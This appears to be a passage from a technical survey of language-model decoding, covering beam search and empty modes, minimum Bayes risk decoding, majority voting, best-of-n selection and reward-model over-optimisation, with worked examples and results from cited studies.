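Eikema and Aziz found something similar in real models, which they trained to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali. Plain samples had roughly the same lengths as human translations, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. When they drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence, at least one was empty for 3% to 33% of sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, an empty translation appeared 1.2 times on average. They didn't search for their models' exact modes, but a translation this rare can still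 be the mode. The 1,000 samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average for German and English news, and less than 1% for the Sinhala and Nepali test sets. Eikema and Aziz argued that when probability is spread this thinly, the mode is a poor summary of what the model has learned.

The beam search output was missing from the 1,000 samples for more than half of the German and English news sentences, and for over 90% of the Sinhala and Nepali ones. Beam search still produced much better translations than a typical sample. On English-to-German news, it scored 34.9 on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation, while single samples averaged 20.5. So favouring probable tokens improves translations, at least up to a point. Eikema and Aziz regard single samples as a way to inspect the model. For choosing an output, they recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which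 picks the candidate that agrees best with the other samples.

The most probable sequence can be unrepresentative even when it isn't short. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a source that emits A with probability 0.8 at every step. Over 100 steps, the most probable sequence is all As, with a probability of about 2 in 10 billion. Nearly all draws contain roughly 80 As. Each of those sequences is far less probable than the all-A sequence, but there are vastly more of them. Information theorists call this large group the typical set. This helps explain why decoders that search for high-probability sequences tend to produce flat, repetitive text.

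Yoshida and colleagues traced bad modes to contaminated training data. Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples are replaced by one of ten equally likely bad texts, and a model learns the resulting distribution perfectly. If a sentence has 20 equally good translations, a good one remains the mode as long as $\epsilon$ is below 1/3. For a scientific abstract that could be written in $2^{100}$ ways, $\epsilon$ must be below $7.9\times10^{-30}$. If one training example in a trillion is bad, the model's most likely abstract is a bad text, although sampling would produce a bad text only once in a trillion draws on average.

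They also give a case where the mode does better than sampling. If each word in a 100-word story has a one-in-ten chance of being misspelled, samples contain ten mistakes on average, and only about 1 in 38,000 ($0.9^{100}$) has none. (The paper gives $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) Yet the mode has no mistakes, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. Mode-seeking removes errors that take many different forms but is vulnerable to errors that always take the same form.

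### What beam search adds

None of this explains why a narrow beam works as well as it does. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for an objective that beam search maximises exactly. They start from surprisal, the negative log-probability of a token, $u_t = -\ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$. For greedy decoding, the objective is

$$\ln p(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_t \big(u_t(y_t) - \min_{v} u_t(v)\big)^2$$

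The penalty grows with the square of the gap between the chosen token's surprisal and the lowest surprisal available at that step. When $\lambda = 0$, the highest-scoring text is the mode, and as $\lambda$ grows without limit, it becomes the greedy output. A version for sets of texts gives beam search.

Meister and colleagues connect this penalty to a hypothesis from cognitive science that speakers prefer to spread information evenly. For example, in "How big is the family that you cook for?", the optional word "that" signals the start of a clause, so the next word doesn't have to signal it too. On this view, beam search works because it happens to favour text that spreads information evenly.

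Almost any decoder maximises some objective, so the experiments matter more than the derivation. On 1,000 English-to-French sentences, ordinary beam search scored 36.4 BLEU at width 5, 32.8 at width 100 and 14.7 at width 500. When Meister and colleagues added penalties of this kind to the score, BLEU stayed near 36 even at width 500. But simply dividing the score by translation length gave 35.1 BLEU at width 500, so most of the drop was due to length.

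Evenness may also be an inaccurate description of what helps. An empty translation is perfectly even by the variance measure, because it consists of one token and so its surprisals have zero variance. The measures closest to pure evenness performed worst in the experiments, and Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because they don't also penalise high surprisal. In the Thai headline example, the empty translation has all its 7.91 nats of surprisal in one step, which gives a square of 62.6. If the twelve-token translation spread its 9.60 nats evenly, its squares would add up to only 7.7. Subtracting 0.04 times the sum of squares from each log-probability would then be enough to rank it above the empty translation. A narrow beam has a similar effect, since it rarely keeps a text that takes one very improbable step, even if that step would end the text and avoid all further surprisal.

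### Probability as a ranking

Stahlberg and Byrne write that "the model often prefers an empty translation". This is true only if we read probability as a ranking of texts from worse to better. The model in the ten-word example gives 99.9% of its probability to full translations, but divides it among 59,049 of them. The empty translation is therefore more probable than any single full translation, though far less probable than all of them together.

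If a translation is better than a blank page, it is still better when every word in it has two synonyms, so a ranking by quality would not change. Probabilities have to sum to one, so each new synonym takes a share from the others and can push every full translation below the empty one. The model's supposed preference for an empty translation also appears when the sentence grows from six words to seven, even though the model would leave a sentence untranslated just as often as before.

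A decoder that seeks the mode ranks outputs by probability, and the reason for doing so comes from whoever chooses the decoder. Eikema and Aziz point out that picking the mode is the best policy if only an exact match with the right answer earns credit. That is reasonable for a multiple-choice question but not for translation, where many answers are acceptable.

Stahlberg and Byrne's criticism is still partly valid. A competent translator almost never returns an empty translation, so a model that would do so once in a thousand attempts has a defect. But the 51.8% figure measures how often the empty translation is more probable than any other single translation, not the size of that defect.

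### Modes of larger language models

Yoshida and colleagues extended exact search to models with 7 billion parameters, using 1,000 instructions as prompts. LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, had an empty mode for 70.7% of them. Two versions fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Guanaco, had empty modes for 16% and 7.7%. Their fine-tuning data always contained full answers, which presumably made an empty reply less probable. LLaMA's non-empty modes often repeated the prompt, and for 46 prompts Alpaca's mode was a placeholder meaning "no output".

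The results across prompts fit the explanation that an empty reply can be the mode because good answers split the probability among themselves. LLaMA's non-empty modes mostly came from factual questions with a single answer, while the prompts that gave Alpaca and Guanaco empty modes were generally more open-ended. Empty modes were also more common for prompts that called for longer answers, even though the probability of an empty reply stayed level or fell as the expected length increased.

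Yoshida and colleagues searched a translation model and a story-writing model for the most probable non-empty output of a given length, up to 12 tokens. When the length allowed a complete sentence, the results were nearly always fluent and relevant. This agrees with Stahlberg and Byrne's finding that exact search does no harm at a fixed length, but neither experiment shows what the most probable long answers look like.

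Beam search remains common in translation with large language models. *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) uses it across a wide range of languages, citing common practice and recent evidence that it suits these models. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested wider beams on a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on 100,000 German–English sentence pairs. They brought the wording closer to the human translation, as measured by BLEU, but had little effect on a measure of similarity in meaning.

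### The model's log-probability as a reward

Outside translation, a text's probability can be a useful guide to whether it is correct. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, use the term "sharpening" for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of. Their simplest measure of certainty is the model's log-probability for the whole answer, $r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \ln p(y \mid x)$. Maximising this reward with no other constraint gives the mode, which is the model's most probable answer.

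They approximated the most probable answer by drawing up to 50 answers at temperature 1 and keeping the one with the highest probability. On seven models and six tasks in mathematics, logic and science, this always beat a single sample. The results against greedy decoding were mixed, though every model improved on at least one task and every task had at least one model that improved. Correct answers tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones for every combination of model and task they examined.

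Most of the gain came from the first 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number grew. This happened either because the model was weak and its probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were correct, or because the rule picked short answers, which are more probable but leave out the reasoning steps that lead to the right result. GPT-3.5 had the second problem on school mathematics. Dividing the log-probability by the answer's length generally gave larger improvements.

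Sampling limits the damage from this reward, much as a narrow beam does in translation. In the ten-word example, the most probable of 50 samples would be the empty text about 5% of the time. With 1,000 samples, this would rise to 63%, so the translator would get worse as it approximated the mode better.

*When are likely answers right?* (2026) tested the link between probability and correctness across eight decoding methods, 14 models from the Qwen and Olmo families, and six datasets. It found no uniform relationship, so anyone using log-probability as a reward has to check that it works for each model and task.

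Huang and colleagues also proved that greedy decoding always finds the mode if the mode has a probability above one half. Every beginning of the mode then has a probability above one half too, so its next token is always more probable than the alternatives. The plane wording in the Lyon example has a probability of only 0.36, and greedy decoding misses it. Training that makes a model reproduce its own most probable answers can therefore aim to raise the mode's probability above one half, because no further search is necessary after that.

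## Minimum Bayes risk decoding and voting over samples

Greedy decoding, beam search and exact search all look for probable text. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding looks for a text that would serve well whichever answer turns out to be right. It chooses the candidate

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h} \sum_{y} p(y \mid x)\, u(h, y)$$

where $u(h,y)$ is the utility of producing $h$ when $y$ would have been the ideal output. The sum is the expected utility of $h$. The name comes from an equivalent version that minimises expected loss, which statisticians call Bayes risk.

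This is the textbook rule for deciding under uncertainty. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (Bertsch, Xie and colleagues, 2023) traces its roots to Bernoulli in 1738 and its use in language processing to the 1990s. Nobody knows the ideal translation in advance, so, as Eikema and Aziz put it, the model fills in the ideal decisions probabilistically. In theory, these probabilities are the model's beliefs, and the utility $u$ expresses the preferences of whoever designs the decoder. *MBRS* (Deguchi, Sakai and colleagues, 2024), which presents a software library for the method, defines $u$ as a preference relation, under which one text ranks above another if it scores higher against the same reference.

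### Three utilities for the trip to Lyon

Suppose first that a text has utility 1 if it exactly matches the ideal text and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is then its own probability, so the rule returns the mode, which is the first plane wording, with probability 0.36. Now suppose that a text has utility 1 if it recommends the right means of travel and 0 otherwise. Each of the three train wordings then has an expected utility of 0.6 and each of the two plane wordings has 0.4, so the rule returns a train wording.

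A designer could also treat some mistakes as worse than others. Suppose flying when the train was the better choice is still worth 0.5, because the traveller arrives, while going to the station when only the plane would do is worth 0. The train still scores 0.6, but the plane now scores $0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.7$.

| What earns credit | Best train text | Best plane text | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
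| Exact match only | 0.24 | 0.36 | Plane |
| Right means of travel | 0.60 | 0.40 | Train |
| Right means, half credit for a needless flight | 0.60 | 0.70 | Plane |

The model's probabilities are the same in every row. In the third row, the recommendation is the plane even though the model gives the train a higher probability, so we can't tell from a recommendation alone which option is more likely under the model.

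Picking the most probable text therefore assumes a utility that gives a good paraphrase of the ideal answer no more credit than gibberish. Even modest credit for paraphrases can change the choice. If an answer with the right means of travel but different wording gets a fraction $w$ of full credit, the first train wording scores $0.24 + 0.36w$ and the first plane wording scores $0.36 + 0.04w$. The train wording scores higher once $w$ exceeds 0.375.

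Minimum Bayes risk decoding also avoids the empty translations that exact search returns. In the earlier ten-word example, if the utility is the share of words that match, any full translation scores about 0.33 because it matches a typical sample on a third of the words. The empty translation scores only 0.001, the probability that a sample is also empty.

### Estimating expected utility from samples

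The sum runs over every possible text, so a practical decoder has to estimate it. Eikema and Aziz draw $N$ texts by plain sampling and average the utility over them:

$$\hat{\mu}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u(h, y_n)$$

In the simplest version, the samples also serve as the candidates, and the decoder keeps the one that agrees best with the rest. This takes $N^2$ comparisons, or 164,025 for 405 samples. Eikema and Aziz got better translations with 100,500 comparisons by comparing 1,005 candidates with 100 samples. In their experiments on three language pairs, quality rose steadily as $N$ grew from 30 to 405, whereas beam search gets worse when it searches more thoroughly.

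Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, proved a rate for this improvement. They measure the shortfall in expected utility compared with the best possible choice, where the expectation is over the texts that people would write. For a utility between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shortfall after $n$ samples is at most

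$$3\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}} + \frac{36}{n}\sqrt{d \ln d} + 2\,W(P_{\text{human}}, P_{\text{model}})$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions in the vectors that represent the texts, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is small when little work would turn one distribution into the other. For large $n$ the sampling error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes about four times as many samples. The last term doesn't shrink with $n$, because more samples give a better estimate of what the model's distribution implies but can't correct the distribution itself. If the designer's utility differs from the true one, that error adds a similar term that doesn't shrink.

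The bound's form is more useful than its numerical value. With 768 dimensions, a common number for text embeddings, the second term alone stays above 1 until $n$ passes about 2,570. The bound is uninformative for smaller $n$ because a shortfall can never exceed 1. The proof also assumes that the utility is an inner product of two vectors, which excludes COMET and MetricX, two trained metrics that translation researchers often use as utilities.

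### Majority voting

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, better known as majority voting. A model writes out its reasoning and a final answer several times, and the decoder returns the most common answer. Bertsch and colleagues show that this is MBR decoding with a utility of 1 if two texts end in the same answer and 0 otherwise. The second Lyon utility has this form, with the means of travel as the answer. Voting therefore returns the mode of the answers rather than of the full texts, adding up the probabilities of all the lines of reasoning that lead to each answer.

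This view also explains why voting worked better over samples than over beam search outputs in the original experiments. Samples give a fair estimate of how probable each answer is, unlike a list of the highest-scoring texts.

Early gains from voting were large. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that PaLM-540B, a Google model from 2022, got 56.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K right with a single chain of reasoning and 74.4% with a vote over 40 samples.

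Voting sharpens the distribution over answers, much as a low temperature does. If 60% of samples recommend the train, a vote of five returns the train 68% of the time, a vote of 25 about 85% and a vote of 101 about 98%. If the decoder prints a random sample from those that gave the winning answer, the divergence of its output distribution from the model's approaches 0.51 nats as the number of samples grows.

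Whether sharpening helps depends on how the errors are spread. *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (2026) attributes the success of voting to correct answers clustering while errors disperse. Suppose a model gets a problem right 30% of the time. If its errors are spread over seven wrong answers at 10% each, a vote over many samples is nearly always right. If one wrong answer has 40%, the vote nearly always picks it, and a single sample would do better.

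*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found the second situation to be common when two small Qwen and Llama models answered 198 hard science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 points.

Voting has fewer errors to correct in reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested eight open models with eight samples per problem. On MATH-500, voting added 1.1 percentage points for the reasoning models, which already scored about 95% or more with one sample, and 3.5 for the others. In both groups, the gain equaled about a quarter of the errors made with one sample.

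Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, can run with reasoning on or off, so Althoubi could use the same weights to compare how often two wrong answers to the same problem match. They matched more often with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, and for the 32B model on MATH-500 the probability rose from 0.30 to 0.49. Reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right, by a factor of 2.7 on average, and the two effects roughly cancelled. But the remaining errors look more like a consensus, so agreement between samples is weaker evidence of correctness than the early results suggested.

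Some of the agreement among samples has nothing to do with content. Althoubi cites work by Ding in which shuffling the options of multiple-choice questions cut the accuracy of a majority vote from 50% to 29%. By the working definition given earlier, a vote that follows an option's position doesn't reflect a preference, however lopsided the vote is.

Althoubi tested giving confident answers more weight across 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and found none that significantly beat plain voting after correcting for the number of tests. The weighted vote nearly always picked the same answer as the plain vote, and where it differed it was right 56.3% of the time. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) recommends separately counting the wrong answers that such a method corrects and the right answers that it replaces with wrong ones, because average accuracy shows only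 the difference between the two.

### Changing the utility

If the designer's utility really supplies the preferences, changing it should change the output in predictable ways. Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this with several utilities based on overlap between texts. One of them, chrF, compares short sequences of characters, and a setting determines whether it puts more weight on precision (how much of the candidate appears in the reference) or on recall (how much of the reference appears in the candidate). These are the average lengths of their German-to-French translations:

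| Source of the translations | Mean length in tokens |
|---|---|
| Human translators | 20.19 |
| Plain sampling | 19.99 |
| Beam search with length normalisation | 19.62 |
| MBR with BLEU | 19.55 |
| MBR with chrF weighted towards precision | 18.02 |
| MBR with chrF weighted towards recall | 20.89 |

A short candidate can score well on precision by leaving out anything doubtful, while a long one has more chances to cover the reference. The model's samples had nearly the right length, so the errors in the last two rows come from the utility. Rare words also earn little credit for overlap because few other samples contain them, and MBR decoding used common words too often, though less so than beam search.

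The same mechanism protects against errors that make a sample unlike the others. When Müller and Sennrich replaced about 10% of the training translations with copies of the source sentence, around half of the beam search outputs were copies, compared with under 10% for MBR decoding. On ordinary test sentences, however, MBR decoding didn't generally beat beam search.

MBR decoding tends to improve scores on the metric it uses as its utility more than it improves anything else. In an English-to-German test by Deguchi and colleagues, MBR decoding with BLEU as the utility scored 25.6 BLEU, slightly above beam search's 25.1, but its COMET score was 75.2, below beam search's 77.3.

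Trained metrics agree better with human judgement, but they make errors, and a decoder that picks the highest-scoring of many candidates will tend to pick ones the metric overrates. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, call this metric bias. They sampled 128 translations of each sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Using MetricX as the utility lowered the average MetricX error score from 1.58 for greedy decoding to 0.66. XCOMET-XXL, a different trained metric, also rated these translations above the greedy ones.

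In professional-style error annotation, however, raters marked the errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs, and MBR decoding with a single metric was generally no better than greedy decoding. The MetricX translations from Chinese to English were significantly worse. In one passage, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. With MetricX or XCOMET-XXL as the utility, the decoder chose a fluent sentence in which the seller says the item isn't in stock.

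Earlier studies had found that people preferred MBR translations. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, and that newer models are already fluent under greedy decoding, which makes the metric's mistakes more noticeable. Raters found translations significantly better than those from greedy decoding when the decoder combined many metrics, ranking the candidates under each one and choosing the candidate with the best average rank. A mistranslation has to score well on most of the metrics to be chosen this way. The evidence is limited because only one person rated each translation and all the translations came from one model.

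Speech recognition is a cleaner test because a transcript has far fewer acceptable versions than a translation. Jinnai (2025), in *Re-evaluating Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Automated Speech Recognition Tasks*, compared MBR decoding with beam search, mainly on versions of OpenAI's Whisper. Jinnai used BLEU as the utility, rather than the usual word error rate, so that the decoder wouldn't optimise the same metric used to evaluate it. On clean English recordings, the word error rate of Whisper-large-v3 was 3.6% with a beam of width 20, 3.1% with MBR decoding over four samples and 2.9% with MBR decoding over 64 samples.

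MBR decoding did better in most settings, but not all. On meeting recordings with added noise, it raised the word error rate from 38.0% to 56.8%, though the MetricX score improved slightly. Jinnai also points out that MBR decoding picks a text near the centre of the model's own distribution. If a model tends to cut sentences short, the transcript it picks will probably be short too.

### Are the probabilities still beliefs?

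Keeping the model's probabilities separate from the designer's choice of utility requires samples that represent the model's distribution. Designers often change that distribution before sampling. Kovacs and colleagues used epsilon sampling, which discards tokens below a fixed probability, as did Jinnai, and majority voting usually runs at a temperature below 1. Eikema and Aziz found that nucleus samples and beam search outputs both bias estimates of utility.

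This can reverse a decision. At a per-token temperature of 0.5, the Lyon model recommends the train 69% of the time instead of 60%. Under the third utility, the train then scores 0.69 and the plane $0.31 + 0.5 \times 0.69 \approx 0.65$, so the output switches from plane to train. Lowering the temperature changes the output just as changing the utility could.

Bertsch and colleagues recommend using two sets of texts. Plain samples serve as evidence about what the ideal output might be, and a second set, drawn at a lower temperature, supplies good candidates. The designer can then be as selective about candidates as they like without distorting the evidence. In a summarisation experiment, they also reweighted the evidence with the length normalisation that helps beam search, but the score for overlap with human summaries fell from 47.7 to 44.3. They suggest that the reweighting made the estimates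 noisy.

A trained metric used as the utility, such as MetricX, learned its scores from human ratings, so its ranking reflects partly the raters' preferences and partly accidents of training. The designer who chose the metric may not agree that the out-of-stock sentence is better, or even know that the metric ranks it higher. The metric's scores also depend on the model's probabilities. Kovacs and colleagues note that MetricX compares a candidate only with the other samples and never with the source sentence, so an invented detail that many samples share can raise a candidate's score. Averaging over several metrics reduces the errors specific to each one but can't remove an error they share.

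The most basic difficulty is that a base model's training fits its probabilities to the texts people write. For translation, this is close to what the minimum Bayes risk rule requires, since a good human translation is a reasonable ideal. For a mathematics problem, how often people write an answer may not match the chance that it is correct, so the match has to be tested.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) ran such a test on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, grouping answers by meaning. Base models were well calibrated, so answers that made up 70% of the samples were right about 70% of the time. Either instruction tuning or step-by-step reasoning could break this calibration. On mathematics, base models were calibrated when they answered immediately but miscalibrated when they reasoned first, as they normally do in majority voting. Althoubi similarly found that in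 Qwen3-8B, a higher log-probability for the answer correlated with correctness when reasoning was off but with error when it was on.

This effect of reward training is unsurprising. Suppose a model believes that the train is the right choice with probability 0.6, and training rewards it only for correct recommendations. It gets the most reward by recommending the train every time. Its samples then show the choice it was trained to make, and the 0.6 no longer appears in them. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 and found that the chat version's answers depended more on the question's phrasing, which also makes it hard to read that version's probabilities as beliefs about the subject of the question.

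Further training may restore some of what was lost. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) proposes adding a reward for agreement among samples that tracks correctness to the usual reward for correct answers. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models to sample from mathematical distributions and found that they also became better at random choices expressed in ordinary language. Sampling accurately is a more limited skill than having accurate beliefs, since a model can learn to imitate a fair coin without learning how likely it is to be wrong about chemistry.

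Majority voting can tolerate considerable miscalibration, because it only needs the right answer to be the most frequent one. If reward training moves a model from recommending the train 60% of the time to always recommending it, a large vote still picks the train. Utilities that account for how bad each mistake is are more sensitive to miscalibration. Under the third Lyon utility, the plane has the higher expected utility on the original model's samples, 0.7 to 0.6, but the train has the higher one on the reward-trained model's samples, 1 to 0.5. The designer's concern about stranding the traveller no longer affects the choice, because none of the samples represent the possibility that only the plane would do.

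## Best-of-n selection with a reward model

Best-of-n selection draws $n$ texts by plain sampling, scores each with a reward model, and outputs the text with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk decoding instead scores each candidate by comparing it with the model's other samples. The sharpening experiments that kept the most probable of 50 answers used best-of-50, with the model's own log-probability as the reward.

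Best-of-n selection is simple and works well. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which it improved results more than reinforcement learning did for the same departure from the original model. Some developers also train new models to imitate the outputs it selects.

### How far selection can move the output

The decoder can only output a text that it has drawn. Each draw produces a given text $y$ with probability $p(y \mid x)$, so the chance that $y$ appears at least once in $n$ draws is at most $n$ times that. The policy $q$ therefore satisfies

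$$q(y \mid x) \le n\,p(y \mid x)$$

This holds for every reward model, including a malicious one, and it holds for groups of texts as well as single ones. If one in 10,000 of the model's answers contains a dangerous instruction, at most 16 in 10,000 of the answers from best-of-16 will. (Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution, get their safety guarantee from a limit of this kind.)

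When no two texts have the same score, there is also an exact formula. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a plain sample scores no higher than $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the probability that it scores strictly lower. The best of $n$ samples scores no higher than $y$ only if all $n$ do, so

$$q(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^-(y)^n$$

To get a limit on the KL divergence, picture the texts laid out along a line from 0 to 1 in order of score, each taking up a length equal to its probability. Plain sampling picks a random point $u$ on the line. Best-of-n picks $n$ points and keeps the one furthest to the right, which has density $n u^{n-1}$. The divergence of this density from the uniform one is

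$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The reader sees which text the point fell on but not its exact position. Discarding information can't increase KL divergence, so this number is an upper bound on the divergence of best-of-n from the model.

| $n$ | Largest possible increase in a text's probability | Limit on KL divergence (nats) | Highest possible win rate |
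|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4-fold | 0.64 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 16-fold | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 1,000 | 1,000-fold | 5.91 | 99.9% |

The win rate is how often the selected text outscores a fresh plain sample, with ties counting half. Beirami and colleagues prove that it is at most $n/(n+1)$, because the fresh sample has at least a one in $n+1$ chance of being the best of all $n+1$ samples.

The KL formula is not always exact, although many earlier papers treated it as such. Beirami and colleagues show this with a model that has two equally likely outputs and a reward that favours one of them. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all $n$ draws produce it, which has probability $2^{-n}$. The true divergence therefore stays below $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as $n$ increases. The two outputs have different scores, so the formula can be wrong even without ties.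 It is accurate when the decoder is unlikely to draw the same text twice, as with long open-ended answers. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?", it was already quite inaccurate at about 20 samples from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters.

### Best-of-n on the trip to Lyon

Suppose a reward model ranks the second plane wording first, perhaps because raters liked its cheerful tone, although the language model writes it only 4% of the time. The three train wordings come next in order, and the first plane wording comes last.

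| Text, from highest to lowest reward | Model | $n=4$ | $n=16$ | $n=1{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plane, wording 2 | 0.04 | 0.151 | 0.480 | 1.000 |
| Train, wording 1 | 0.24 | 0.581 | 0.515 | 0.000 |
| Train, wording 2 | 0.18 | 0.184 | 0.005 | 0.000 |
| Train, wording 3 | 0.18 | 0.068 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Plane, wording 1 | 0.36 | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 0.60 | 1.57 | 3.22 |

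With 16 samples, the decoder draws the response with the highest reward at least once with probability $1 - 0.96^{16} \approx 0.48$, and it outputs that response whenever it draws it. It almost never outputs the first plane wording, which is the most probable text under the language model.

As the number of samples increases, the system recommends the train more often and then less often: 60% of the time with one sample, 83% with four, 52% with 16 and never with 1,000. The language model and the reward model are the same in every column, but someone who saw only the recommendations might conclude that the system's preference had changed twice.

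### The tilted distribution and soft best-of-n

Best-of-n has only one setting, $n$, and it pays no attention to how much better one text is than another. The KL-penalised objective used in reward training does take the size of the difference into account. Its exact solution is the tilted distribution,

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y')/\beta\big)}$$

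which multiplies each text's probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales. A smaller $\beta$ gives the reward more influence.

The sum again runs over every possible text. Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment*, approximate the tilted distribution with a small change to best-of-n. Their decoder draws $n$ texts and then picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. They prove that the KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the decoder's output is at most

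$$\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\mathrm{CV}^2}{n}\right)$$

where $\mathrm{CV}$ is the standard deviation of $\exp(r/\beta)$ under the model, divided by its mean. For large $n$ the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and they show that no better rate is possible in general.

If the reward is 1 for the second plane wording and 0 for everything else, and $\beta = 0.5$, the tilted distribution gives that wording a probability of 23.5%. Soft best-of-n gives it 10.9% with four samples, 18.6% with 16 and 23.4% with 1,000, while ordinary best-of-n gives it 15%, 48% and 100% with the same numbers of samples. In soft best-of-n, more samples approximate the tilted distribution more accurately, and $\beta$ sets how much the reward counts.

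As $\beta$ approaches 0, soft best-of-n becomes ordinary best-of-n and the guarantee stops being useful. For rewards between 0 and 1, Verdun and colleagues simplify the bound to $\sinh^2(1/(2\beta))/n$. With $\beta = 0.1$ this is about 5,500 divided by $n$, so the bound is very weak until $n$ reaches the thousands. A tilted distribution with a small $\beta$ puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring text, and if that text is rare, the decoder needs many draws to find it.

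The two papers reach different conclusions about how efficient ordinary best-of-n is, but they use different measures of success. In an example with three outputs, Verdun and colleagues found that best-of-n got less reward than the tilted distribution at the same KL divergence until $n$ was about 50. The rewards were 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820, so a method that ignored their sizes was at a disadvantage. Beirami and colleagues, also using three outputs, found best-of-n close to optimal, but they measured success by win rate, which depends only on the order of the scores, as best-of-n does.

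Another alternative is to keep drawing until a text reaches a set score. If a fraction $w$ of samples reach it, this takes $1/w$ draws on average, with a KL divergence of $\ln(1/w)$ and a win rate of $1 - w/2$. With an average of 16 draws, the win rate is 96.9%, higher than for best-of-16, but the divergence is 2.77 nats. Lowering the threshold to match best-of-16's divergence of 1.84 nats reduces the win rate to 92.0%, which is lower than for best-of-16. The threshold rule therefore wins more often than best-of-n for the same average number of draws, but less often for the same divergence.

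### Over-optimisation

All these win rates come from the reward model's own scores, so they don't show whether people would prefer the selected texts. As a decoder selects more strongly for a proxy reward, the true reward often rises at first and then falls, which researchers call over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. Human ratings cost too much to collect at the necessary scale, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. Then they selected answers with a proxy and scored the results with the gold model. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

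$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy. They chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The curve peaks at $d = a/(2b)$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at 16 samples, the selected answers are no better than unselected ones once $n$ reaches about 4,200, and they are worse beyond that.

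Larger proxies had smaller values of $b$, so the decline was gentler. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from selection but reached its peak at almost the same KL divergence. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, $d(a - b \ln d)$, and used far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare how strongly different methods optimise.

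Over-optimisation can occur without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on comparisons. They used GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality and found that the reinforcement learning curve fitted these methods too.

Random error in the reward can't explain the decline by itself. If true quality and an independent error both follow normal distributions with the same spread, then on average half of any high score is error. In units of one standard deviation of true quality, best-of-16 picks a text with an average score of 2.5 and an average quality of 1.25. For best-of-1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The selected text's average quality is lower than its average score, but it still rises with more samples.

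Gao and colleagues argue that the decline occurs mainly because selection finds texts unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may score very long answers highly even when the extra length makes them worse.

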